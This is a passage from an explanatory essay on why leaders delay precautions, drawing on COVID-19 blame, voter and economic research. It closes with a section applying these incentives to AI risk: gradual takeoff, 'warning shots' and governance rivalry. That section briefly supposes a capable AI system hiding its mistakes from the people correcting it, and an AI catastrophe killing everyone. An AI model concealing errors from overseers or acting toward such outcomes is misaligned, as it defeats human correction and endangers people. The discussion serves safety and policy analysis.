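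Fox and Van Weelden's *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* reaches a similar result without corruption. In their model, the public can't observe a policymaker's ability or actions, and judges them only by what happens. If a disaster is rare enough, a policymaker who wants to keep the job neglects to prevent it, even when it would be catastrophic. For example, if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening during a leader's term, a leader who does nothing about it has a 99% chance of looking just as good as one who prevented it, and can spend the time on something voters will notice.

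Voters' anger after a disaster can also be rational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that a disaster gives voters new information about their leaders, so it can change how they vote even if they don't blame anyone for the weather. A flood shows whether the mayor maintained the pumps, while a false alarm reveals much less because a sensible leader sometimes takes precautions that prove unnecessary. Rational voters should therefore punish lateness more than false alarms, as in the illustrative numbers, but the difference in punishment would still have to be enormous to make leaders act at a 5% risk.

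### Voters like prevention more than politicians think

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked voters what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should prioritise preventing disasters, while 20% chose relief. Prevention had majority support even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. Respondents still preferred prevention after reading a list of arguments for relief.

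Gilens and colleagues also tested whether prevention could win votes. They asked people to imagine their state's governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

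People may say this in a survey and vote differently. As a check, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 measures for disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures put to them by legislatures. That is nine of the 11, when about eight would be normal, which is some evidence that voters don't reject prevention but not that they especially favour it. Governments had also proposed several of the measures soon after a disaster, when support is likely to be highest.

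These results can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's because everyone who took the survey knew exactly what the governor had done. In real elections, few voters know what their government spends on flood defences, while relief arrives after a disaster that everyone has heard about. Voters can like prevention but not reward it because they don't hear about it. In the model, a government could lower *E* by explaining what it had prevented.

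Other surveys also show more support for prevention than politicians' behaviour would suggest. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median answer, according to Gilens and colleagues, was $48 million for preparation, a far larger share than the government spends. People who had been through a disaster did not support preparation more than others did. But support changed when Bechtel and Mannino varied what they told people about a project's cost and effectiveness, so explaining a precaution may help more than waiting for voters to learn from experience.

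If voters are this favourable, politicians may be misjudging them. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed the public and state legislators for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. In the model, a leader acts on the blame he or she expects, so a leader who remembers what happened to Sencer or Bachelot-Narquin may overestimate *F* and wait when voters would have forgiven a false alarm.

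### Spending money is different from closing businesses

Nearly all of this research is about spending, and none of these studies measured blame for restrictions. The same voter could approve of a government buying masks or developing a test but be furious when it closes restaurants. Masks and tests cost a few dollars per person out of a large budget, whereas closures take away some people's income, and everyone knows the government is responsible.

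In the model, leaders neglect preparation mainly because *L* is small, whereas they delay restrictions mainly because *F* and *E* are large. Buying masks might bring a leader only 0.5 units of blame if nobody needs them, and only 0.2 if they turn out to be useful. If *L* is still 10, the leader should buy them whenever the risk is above about 5%, which is also society's threshold in the earlier example. But voters rarely notice missing masks until a disaster, and by then someone else may be in office. If this leader expects only 0.6 units of blame for the shortage, the threshold rises to 56%.

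Healy and Malhotra's results apply best to the tests, masks and hospital equipment that governments failed to buy in February 2020. Gilens and colleagues' results probably do too, and suggest that a leader who had explained such purchases would have had little to fear. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short advises officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is clearly explained. A lockdown in February could hardly have met those conditions, since opponents could have called it wasteful without anyone being able to prove them wrong.

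The preparedness paradox applies to restrictions as well, and probably more strongly. A lockdown that stops an epidemic early leaves people with closed shops and few deaths, which is also what they would see if the virus had been harmless. But while a town that builds a levee has no identical town without one for comparison, governments can compare their country with others. Once Italy's hospitals were full, a government elsewhere could point to them to show what it was trying to prevent.

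Gailmard and Patty's idea of suspicion also applies here, although the suspicion is about power rather than contracts. Macron's opponents could not see his motives, and postponing the municipal elections would have suited his party, so when they heard he might do it, the precaution looked to them like an excuse.

Restrictions have one political advantage over flood defences because everyone can see them. Healy and Malhotra say the American government may have spent too much on airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because voters could see it and the disaster was fresh in their minds. This suggests that leaders might impose restrictions too slowly before the public is frightened and too readily afterwards.

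Shared blame could produce a similar switch. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that a virus will overwhelm the hospitals. While every other government is waiting, *L* is 6 and the threshold is 57%, so the leader waits too. Then several neighbouring countries lock down. Acting late would now look worse, so *L* rises to 14, and a false alarm would be easier to forgive, so *F* falls to 2. The threshold drops to 2/13, or about 15%, so the leader acts despite having learned nothing new about the virus.

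This resembles what happened in Europe in March 2020, when several countries followed Italy into lockdown within a week. But governments were also learning how bad the virus was, partly from Italy, so they might have acted at about the same time even if none of them had cared about blame. Whitty didn't want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, which is more direct evidence that some advisers didn't want to move alone.

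Fear of blame explains delay and silence better than it explains confident reassurance. A leader who says the virus is under control will look much worse if it isn't, so every such statement raises *L*. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid blame would have said that the risk was uncertain and that officials were preparing for it. The British Cabinet came close to this on 6 February, when it agreed to tell the public that it had a plan. Three weeks later, Trump predicted that cases would soon be close to zero, which left him open to blame if they rose.

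## Did reassurance help the economy or the leaders who offered it?

Leaders who delayed restrictions to protect the economy assumed that restrictions would hurt it more than the virus would. Johnson conceded that he had probably thought so in early March. But frightened customers stay at home whether or not a government tells them to, so the more of the economic damage comes from fear, the less a leader can prevent by delaying restrictions.

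### How much of the slump came from legal orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and the middle of April 2020. A local outbreak can frighten customers and prompt a stay-at-home order in the same week, so a simple comparison of places with and without orders misleadingly suggests that the orders roughly halved visits.

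To separate the two, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, for example, while the neighbouring towns of Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, never did. The equation was roughly

log visits = business effect + area-week effect + *β* × order + *γ* × local deaths + error.

The area-week effect captures anything that kept people throughout the area at home in a given week, including fear. With this effect included, an order reduced visits by only about 7%. Most of the fall in visits happened on both sides of the border.

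Other evidence suggests that fear caused most of the damage. Visits collapsed before most of the orders began, and they fell further in counties with more deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, which a legal order would not make them do. When states and counties lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%. Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the comparison for the summer of 2020, when many states lifted their orders, and for the following autumn and winter, when some brought them back. They found that each change moved visits by about 8%.

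This method probably understates governments' overall effect on the economy. It leaves out anything that affected both sides of a border, including Trump's advice to avoid gatherings and any alarm that Illinois's order caused in Iowa. Visits are also an imperfect measure of spending, since someone who shops half as often may buy twice as much each time.

The orders moved customers from restaurants and bars to grocers, and from "nonessential" shops to "essential" ones. An order could therefore ruin a restaurant even if its total effect on the economy was small.

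### Studies that found larger costs

Other economists blame restrictions for much more of the damage. *The Cost of the Covid-19 Crisis* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2020) compared American households in places that locked down at different times and concluded that lockdowns could account for much of the fall in employment and consumer spending. The later version of the study, which uses several surveys with more than 10,000 respondents, reports that about half of the participants had lost income or wealth because of the virus.

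Goolsbee and Syverson object that Coibion's team asked respondents whether their area was locked down instead of checking the law. This could exaggerate the estimated effect of lockdowns if people who had lost work or were frightened were more likely to say yes. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite Gupta and others, who attribute 60% of the fall in employment to state policies but could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did.

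The reopening of businesses may have mattered more than the end of stay-at-home orders. Dantas and Robbins (2021) estimate that reopening shops explains 34% of the recovery in American consumer spending and reopening restaurants another 15%. That is about half of the recovery, far more than Goolsbee and Syverson's results would suggest. The two findings may be compatible, because people willing to go out still can't spend money in a closed restaurant.

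On the other side, Goolsbee and Syverson cite research on South Korea, where employment fell in the regions with larger outbreaks even though the government imposed no large lockdown. An August 2020 study of Scandinavia by Adam Sheridan and others likewise concluded that social distancing laws reduced economic activity only slightly.

Lifting restrictions quickly did not reliably speed up the recovery either. *Corona Politics* (Herrera, Konradt and colleagues, 2020) compares Croatia and Portugal, which both had strict rules and deep slumps in early April. By the end of June, Croatia's stringency score had fallen from 96 to 36, while Portugal's had fallen only from 82 to about 70. Workplace visits recovered by 35 percentage points in both countries.

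Stay-at-home orders probably caused a small part of the American slump, while closing businesses caused a larger but uncertain part. How much this matters for the timing of restrictions depends on whether they shorten the period of fear. Suppose fear alone keeps visits 53% below normal, and an order lowers them another 7 points. If the order ends the fear one week sooner, the visits regained offset those lost to more than seven weeks of the order. If fear and restrictions each account for 30 points, the order has to shorten the fear by a week for every week it lasts to break even. An early lockdown could do even that if Arnold's team was right that acting a week earlier would have halved its length, but a late or ineffective one might not.

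Lockdowns may still be worthwhile despite these findings. Syverson, quoted by Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, explains that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves. They don't fully consider the harm of infecting others, so there is an economic argument for restricting contact more than people would choose to.

### What American cities learned in 1918

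The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans. Many cities closed schools, theatres and churches and banned public gatherings, but some acted much faster than others. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) used these differences to study 46 cities. It counted a city as strict if it was above the median in both how fast it acted and how long it kept its measures.

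Deaths in the strict cities' worst week were about 50% lower, relative to the average city. Total deaths above the normal level were 24% to 34% lower. Correia and colleagues measured the economic effect using a trade magazine, *Bradstreet's*, which described business conditions in 27 of the cities with words such as "good" or "poor". They turned these descriptions into an index from 0 to 100, which fell by 41 points in the strict cities and by 52 in the others.

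After allowing for other differences between the cities, those with strict measures did about 5 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 14.7 points worse to 4.6 points better. The measures could therefore have done no economic harm, or they could have added a loss as large as a third of the pandemic's whole effect.

Newspapers of the time help explain why the difference was so small. St Paul, in Minnesota, closed its cinemas later than neighbouring Minneapolis, but fear of infection had already cut their audiences by nearly half. St Paul also had 413 excess deaths from flu and pneumonia per 100,000 people, compared with 267 in Minneapolis.

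Correia and colleagues also studied economic growth after the pandemic, which has been the most controversial part of their research. Their first draft, from spring 2020, found that cities with strict public health measures had, if anything, grown faster afterwards. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected that these cities had already been growing faster before 1918. After allowing for this, they found that the effect of the measures was a "noisy zero", an estimate too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

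In their *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi* (2020), Correia and colleagues showed that part of the criticism relied on bad data. Lilley and colleagues had used 1917 population figures that the Census Bureau estimated by extending each city's growth from 1900 to 1910 in a straight line. The figure for Seattle was higher than the city's actual population in 1930. But Correia and colleagues also acknowledged that strict cities had grown faster between 1899 and 1909, and called their own evidence "indicative, not conclusive". The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, cites the first draft as an example of "very fragile" research and calls the criticism "forensic".

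The 2022 version claims only that the measures did not make the economy worse. It estimates that manufacturing employment in 1919 was 10% higher in strict cities, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 20% higher. That is good evidence against a large lasting harm but weak evidence of a benefit. The manufacturing census has no figures for 1915 to 1918, so nobody can check directly whether manufacturing employment was already growing faster in the strict cities just before the flu arrived.

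Correia and colleagues warn against applying the result too readily to COVID-19. The 1918 flu killed far more people of working age, so preventing infections did more to preserve the labour supply. Cities in 1918 also seldom closed ordinary businesses, and many only staggered opening hours. Restrictions in 2020 therefore probably did more economic damage and protected fewer workers than those in 1918.

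Officials can also learn from places that an epidemic reaches first. The 1918 flu spread from east to west, and western cities generally acted faster because they had seen what happened in Boston and Philadelphia. Omaha's health commissioner banned gatherings while the city was still much less affected than the East, saying, "I would rather be blamed for being over cautious than be responsible" for a death.

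### What a president's words changed

If fear caused most of the economic damage in 2020, a leader might hope to limit that damage by making people less afraid. Bolsonaro's attacks on social distancing are the best test of this, because he was telling Brazilians to ignore restrictions while state governors were imposing them.

Ajzenman and colleagues tracked daily social distancing in 3,975 Brazilian municipalities before and after Bolsonaro's rally of 15 March and his broadcast of 24 March. They controlled for state restrictions and for differences between rich and poor places and between urban and rural ones. Distancing in places that had supported Bolsonaro followed nearly the same path as elsewhere before the two events, but fell behind afterwards. Over the month after the rally, the share of people staying near home in those places averaged about 1.1 percentage points lower than it would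 otherwise have been.

Three findings suggest that his message caused the change. His other official broadcasts, which did not attack distancing, had no such effect. The change was concentrated in municipalities with a local television station, active Twitter users or many evangelical Christians, who strongly supported him. The extra spending in pro-Bolsonaro places was all in person, as we would expect if people were going out more.

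The effect was small compared with the general change in behaviour. Between February and early April, the average share of people staying near home rose from 25% to 53%. But the method measures only the gap between municipalities, so it would miss any effect the speeches had on the whole country. It also can't show whether his supporters went out more or his opponents stayed in more.

Even a small change in behaviour can affect an epidemic. In a simulation by Ajzenman and colleagues, an event like the rally led to 9.2% more new infections across the country after ten days. The rise in recorded infections is weaker evidence, because Brazil was testing few people.

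American television seems to have had a similar effect. Ajzenman and colleagues cite *Misinformation during a pandemic*, in which Leonardo Bursztyn and others found that television shows' messages about prevention significantly changed how viewers behaved.

Reassurance can therefore bring customers back, at least for a while. But it also exposes them to infection, and Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits fell as local deaths rose. By persuading people to go shopping, a leader may add to the fear that later keeps them at home.

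### Most leaders became more popular at first

Political scientists call a short-term rise in a leader's support during a national crisis a **rally effect**. They have mostly studied it in wars and after terrorist attacks, but it also appeared in spring 2020.

Herrera and colleagues collected weekly polls from 35 countries between January and July 2020. They measured changes in approval relative to its level when a country recorded its 100th case, so a rise from 40% to 44% counts as a 10% increase. In the first four weeks, most governments gained approval, whatever their policies. Even in countries where cases kept growing quickly, approval rose by about 8% on average.

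Trump gained less than that. His approval was 41.5% at the start of the outbreak and 42.5% four weeks later, a relative gain of about 2%. By July it had fallen about 17% from its February level, one of the three largest losses in the sample. Johnson's government and Bolsonaro's also lost support over those months.

Lockdowns did not generally make governments unpopular at first. According to Herrera and colleagues, Damien Bol and others surveyed people in 15 European countries and found that support for incumbents rose in response to lockdowns. Trump may have been an exception, as Coibion and colleagues found that local lockdowns lowered approval of the president but hardly changed approval of Congress. Governors had ordered most of the lockdowns, so a president could apparently lose support over restrictions someone else had imposed.

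The French municipal elections of 15 March show that the rally could affect votes as well as polls. *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents* (Morisi, Cloléry and colleagues, 2024) uses death records to estimate how far the virus had spread in each town, and compares the votes for nearly 5,000 sitting mayors with their votes in 2014. Mayors did about 2.5 percentage points better in the hardest-hit tenth of towns than in the least affected tenth.

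The mayors had done little to earn these votes, since they had no power to order a lockdown and the epidemic had just begun. Both left-wing and right-wing mayors benefited, and the effect was stronger where people were more anxious. Morisi and colleagues suggest that frightened voters preferred someone familiar. But turnout fell from 63.5% in 2014 to 44.7%, so the people who voted may have been less frightened than those who stayed at home. The rally could do little for Macron's party because he founded it in 2016, so it had no mayors elected under its name in 2014.

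### Voters turned against governments that let cases rise

The rally in government approval faded where the epidemic kept growing. Thirteen weeks after the 100th case, governments in countries with fast-growing outbreaks had lost all the support they had gained. In countries with slower outbreaks, average approval was still higher than before, up from 41% to 48%.

Rising cases hurt governments mainly when their restrictions were loose. Leaving out a few small terms, Herrera and colleagues estimate that

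% change in approval = (−15.97 + 0.17 × stringency) × growth in new cases,

where growth is the logarithm of this week's new cases divided by last week's. If new cases double, growth is about 0.69, and the equation predicts the following.

| Stringency index | Predicted change in approval when new cases double in a week | For a leader with 50% approval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −6.4% | 3.2 points lower |
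| 60 | −4.0% | 2.0 points lower |
| 80 | −1.6% | 0.8 points lower |

At a stringency of about 80 or higher, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Approval also did not rise with economic activity, whether Herrera and colleagues measured activity by visits to workplaces or by electricity use. In some versions of the analysis, governments were more popular where activity had fallen further, probably because those governments had imposed stricter rules.

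If this is right, leaders who tolerated infections to protect the economy lost political support and got nothing in return, at least until July 2020. It also makes Pulejo and Querubín's result more puzzling, because presidents facing an election imposed looser restrictions, which voters seem to have disliked. These presidents may have misjudged what voters wanted, and may also have been thinking about the state of the economy on polling day, when the emergency might be over.

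Later evidence gives some support to the second explanation. *Voting intentions during the later stage of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) analysed a survey of South Korean voters taken a week before the presidential election of March 2022. By then, how people planned to vote was related to their opinions of the economy, the government's overall performance and its pandemic response, but not clearly to their worry about catching the virus. About half of the respondents approved of the pandemic response, but the governing party's candidate narrowly lost.

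These studies show correlations and can't prove that the virus caused the changes in support. Trump's defeat in November 2020 is especially hard to interpret because the result was close in the states that decided it. A small loss of support over the virus could have been enough to defeat him, but so could many other things.

### Success and early action are hard to tell apart

Voters might reward leaders for acting early, or only because few people died, and the usual examples fit both explanations. South Korea's governing party won the April 2020 parliamentary election by a wide margin after the government had tested extensively and contained a large outbreak. But the vote took place during the first wave, when public support for most governments had risen, so the party might have gained some of its votes anyway.

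New Zealand is a better example of a lasting reward. Ardern's Labour Party won an outright majority in October 2020, seven months after the lockdown, when the rally had faded in many other countries. But Ardern had acted early and succeeded, and she governed a remote group of islands. We can't tell from the result whether voters admired her decision or were grateful to have escaped the virus.

Herrera's figures are not enough to answer this question, since they start at the 100th known case and leave out anything a government did earlier. They do suggest that voters gave some credit for effort, because strict governments kept their support even when cases rose. An international survey by Thiemo Fetzer and others, which Herrera and colleagues also use, supports this. In late March and early April, the researchers asked more than 100,000 people whether their government was doing enough. Only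 about 10% of respondents in Peru said their government was not doing enough, compared with more than 80% in the United States. Peru had locked down strictly but went on to have one of the world's highest death rates, so people there were approving of the action before they knew the result.

But early action did not always earn lasting support. Abe asked Japan's schools to close in February, and Japan had far fewer deaths than most rich countries. Yet by July he had suffered one of the largest falls in approval in the sample. Voters had other complaints about his government, and some thought it had done too little after the schools closed.

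### What a leader could have foreseen in February

None of these studies existed in February 2020, but leaders could have foreseen part of the economic result. SARS killed 774 people and cost an estimated $40 billion, or more than $50 million per death. The deaths themselves could not have done that much damage, so most of the cost must have come from people and governments trying to avoid the disease. A finance minister who knew these figures had good reason to expect customers to stay away once the new virus began to spread, with or without a lockdown.

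The political result was much harder to predict. Governments learned that strict lockdowns were popular only after trying them. Ardern could not have known in March that she would eliminate the virus, or that voters would still be grateful in October.

Correctly forecasting the rally in public support would also have given leaders little reason to act in February. Most governments became more popular in the first weeks of their outbreaks, including many that had been slow to respond. Support fell later, in places where cases kept rising. A leader who looked only a month ahead could therefore have expected to gain from the crisis without preparing for it.

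## Would the same incentives apply to early signs of AI danger?

Some AI safety researchers treat the pandemic as a rehearsal for a **gradual takeoff**, in which AI capability grows slowly enough for institutions to see problems and respond before the most dangerous systems exist. According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, people usually consider this safer than a sudden takeoff because AI would transform the economy and society well before any system could threaten human survival. But the extra time helps only if governments act on what they see. In early 2020, most Western governments had at least a month's warning, and many wasted it.

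### Krakovna's comparison with the pandemic

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that a gradual AI takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved first. A gradual takeoff should let governments learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious, but she noted that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities. Governments knew about SARS but did not apply its lessons to a virus that behaved differently. They watched the outbreak in China without stocking up on protective equipment or tests. In March, articles were still calling the virus no worse than flu. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, summarised her argument.

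The comparison with SARS is the most worrying, because success against SARS made officials slower to see that COVID-19 was different. An AI company could likewise learn to correct its systems by catching their mistakes, then find that this method fails on a more capable system that can hide its mistakes.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter's summary, thought AI would be easier to handle in some ways. The pandemic brought many new problems, which he did not expect with AI, and he expected governments to have more time to make decisions. He also argued that developers can prevent dangerous AI from arising, which is not really an option with viruses.

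Shah makes a good point about prevention, since a company can decide not to train a system. The argument about new problems is weaker, because governments also failed at familiar tasks in 2020. France had let its stock of masks run down, and Britain had no plan for mass testing. With more time to respond to AI, an 11-day gap between Cabinet meetings, like Britain's in February 2020, might matter much less. But leaders finally acted in March because their hospitals were about to fill up, and a danger that grows over several years may never make a decision urgent in any particular week.

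### Would a warning shot change anything?

A **warning shot** is a limited AI incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, argued that governments would probably fail to act on one, because they had failed to act on the warning from COVID-19. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Soares thought that even the possibility should have led to a ban on such work. Only a few researchers do it, and no large industry depends on it. If governments could not agree to stop that research, he argued, they would not agree to restrict AI, where companies have enormous sums at stake and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

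Fabian Schimpf replied in a comment that officials believed the virus had come from animals, so they did not see it as a warning shot. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that it takes little imagination to get from a possible laboratory leak to a proven one, but much more to get from the AI systems likely to cause a small disaster to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

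Soares's example has since weakened a little. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, acknowledges in a note that the United States now seems inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though countries have barely coordinated. The commenter Vaniver pointed out that the American government had also paused such funding in 2014, without a pandemic to prompt it.

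The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a broader objection, that COVID-19 is "just one example". Governments can be bad at one problem and good at a harder one. Other commenters cited successes such as the bans on chemical weapons and ozone-damaging CFC gases, and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. But Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Many governments and companies badly want more capable AI. Kokotajlo put the chance of a sane government response at only about 10%.

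*When have warning shots led to international…*, from the newsletter The Option Space, compares disasters that did and did not lead to international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened about 140,000 Americans into leaving their homes, but the harm stayed inside one country and no treaty followed. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe, countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the Soviet Union was already a member.

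The ozone treaty of 1987 also depended on preparation. Scientists had warned about CFCs in 1974, and the chemical industry held off regulation for a decade. When researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations body was ready to host negotiations, and DuPont, a large CFC manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes. Nobody has a safe substitute that would earn AI developers as much money as the most capable AI.

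In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about crises. They argue that rivalry and weak institutions make a binding agreement on AI close to impossible now, and that a crisis could suddenly make one possible. But they count the international response to COVID-19 as a failure, and recommend drafting treaties and giving safety institutes emergency powers before a crisis comes. Soares and Yudkowsky also want governments to prepare before an incident, but they support a halt to frontier AI development, while the Chatham House paper does not say what good regulation would look like.

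Two commenters on Soares's post estimated the chance that a warning shot would lead to a good outcome. Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they could get the plan adopted, and a 5% chance that it would then turn a disaster into a good outcome. Multiplying these gives 0.66%. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot was less than 10% likely, but if one came, he gave an 80% chance that society would put more resources into safety and a 70% chance that this would be enough, or 56% for both.

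Once a warning shot has happened, Lifland's figures imply a success rate of just under 1%, about one-sixtieth of Larsen's. The gap is partly because Lifland counted only cases that would otherwise end in disaster. Larsen was also thinking mainly of AI companies, and largely agreed with Soares about governments. Evan Hubinger and Shah also distinguished between companies and governments, and hoped that an incident would persuade developers to take more care even if politicians did nothing. The pandemic offers little evidence about how developers would react, because no company was developing the virus.

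### Why AI incidents are harder to interpret than outbreaks

Early COVID-19 cases were the same kind of event as later ones, so anyone who knew the doubling time in early 2020 could estimate how many people would have the virus a month later. AI has no daily case count and no agreed measure of danger. If an AI system misbehaves in 1% of tests, nobody can multiply that figure by a growth rate to predict a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unambiguous warning until it is too late.

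Leaders will therefore have more room for motivated reasoning than they did in 2020. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who said after a Microsoft chatbot behaved alarmingly in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that the company can easily fix. Oliver Habryka expected people to blame an AI disaster on one company's evil chief executive. Trump and Johnson could dismiss forecasts in February, but not the full hospitals in Italy by mid-March. A leader could keep dismissing AI incidents for much longer.

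Even a large disaster might barely change sceptics' minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This could be reasonable, because they may have expected such a disaster to provoke strict new rules that would make a worse one less likely, though the post calls this explanation unconvincing.

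*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) tests several possible incidents against a list of requirements. The event has to come early enough and be shocking, sudden and surprising. People also have to blame AI for it and respond by opposing further AI development. A pandemic started with an AI's help would be shocking and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. Governments might also respond by asking for more AI to develop vaccines.

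Cyberattacks have a different weakness, which is that people get used to them. The post contrasts two attacks from before AI could carry them out. In 2015 hackers cut off the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 an attack on the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline did no physical damage, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. If that pattern holds, politicians will react to the incidents that inconvenience voters, which may not be the best evidence of future danger.

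### The economic cost of acting

The economic incentive to play down danger is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for COVID-19. In 2020, a leader who delayed restrictions to protect the economy gained less than expected, because frightened customers stayed home anyway. Until an incident frightens people about AI, customers will keep using it and investors will keep funding it, so nearly all of the economic cost of a restriction would come from the restriction itself. A leader who waits could therefore spare the economy a real loss, at least for a time.

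Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the biggest computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Governments that hope AI will revive their economies have a further reason not to discourage it. Leaders may also fear how the stock market would react to a frank speech about the danger, as they may have in 2020.

But restricting a few developers would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown. Restaurants and schools would stay open, and most people could keep using the AI they already have while a government delayed the next, more capable version. Ordinary voters would mainly go without improvements they had never used, which people rarely miss.

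The companies would notice, however. When a rule costs a few firms billions and each voter a few dollars, the firms have far more reason to fight it. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. In February 2020, no comparable lobby argued for letting the virus spread. Restaurants and airlines opposed restrictions, but they also lost customers to the epidemic itself.

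### The timing of elections

In February 2020, Trump could be almost certain that an uncontrolled epidemic would reach voters before the November election. The timing of a serious AI incident is seldom so predictable. If one had a 10% chance of happening in any year, a leader facing voters in one year would have a 10% chance of having to answer for it before the vote, and a leader with four years left would have a 34% chance. The leader with less time can more easily gamble that no incident will happen before the vote, and a leader about to retire may never have to answer for one.

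On the other hand, the evidence that governments eased COVID-19 restrictions before elections mostly concerns closed workplaces, limits on movement and bans on gatherings, which voters feel directly. A rule requiring a developer to test a model for another two months would hardly affect voters by polling day, so a leader would have less reason to relax it. Elections may therefore give leaders less reason to prevent an AI disaster than to control the virus, but also less reason to oppose modest restrictions.

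### Blame for acting early or late

In the earlier model of blame, the threshold was *F* / (*F* + *L* − *E*), where *F* is the blame for a false alarm, *L* is the blame for acting late, and *E* is the blame for the costs of a precaution that worked. AI could raise or lower each of these numbers. The figures below are again only illustrations.

| Situation | *F* | *L* | *E* | The leader acts early if the chance is above |
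|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4 | 10 | 3 | 36% |
| A rival country gains ground during the restrictions | 8 | 10 | 6 | 67% |
| The restrictions affect only a few developers | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Nobody can prove that AI caused the disaster | 4 | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| A published warning makes lateness hard to excuse | 4 | 20 | 3 | 19% |

The blame for a false alarm probably depends on what the leader does. A requirement to report incidents would be so minor that few people would remember it if the danger proved small. A long halt to AI development could cause a country to lose its lead over a rival, and opponents would remind voters of it for years. The preparedness paradox would also be harder to overcome. During the pandemic, governments could point to Italy to show what the virus could do. A country that restricted AI could point only to disasters elsewhere, and if there were none,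 critics would say that other countries had done fine without restrictions.

Kokotajlo suggested the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, as a possible example of governments behaving sensibly. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs before 2000, and then little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the danger was never serious.

Leaders of most countries could share the blame for acting late, as they did in 2020, and they could also blame the companies. A European prime minister could truthfully say that the important decisions were made elsewhere. The American and Chinese leaders would find this harder, because most of the companies building the most capable AI are in their countries. Shared blame is therefore probably a stronger excuse for AI than it was for the virus in most countries, but a weaker one in the United States and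 China.

### Rivalry, and a threat to leaders themselves

A country that locked down in March 2020 protected its own people even if its neighbours did nothing, but stopping work on dangerous AI protects a country much less if a rival builds it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the United States and China as competing for an advantage that neither could let the other have. This rivalry also weakens the kind of chain reaction that may have helped spread lockdowns across Europe, because if one country restricts AI, its rivals may see a chance to overtake it.

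Some people think leaders will act anyway because their own survival would be at stake. The post *Warning shots* argues that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison, because politicians could mostly get away with waiting in earlier disasters, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so they should treat AI like a possible war. The commenter LawrenceC likewise expected governments to take a threat to the state more seriously than a pandemic.

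The model of blame needs a change to cover this, because after such a disaster nobody would be left to blame the leader. Let *D* be the leader's own loss from the disaster, *p* the chance that the threat is real, and *q* the chance that acting early would prevent the disaster. The leader's expected loss is

(1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × [*q* × *E* + (1 − *q*) × *D*] for acting early, and

*p* × *D* for waiting.

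The leader therefore does better to act early if

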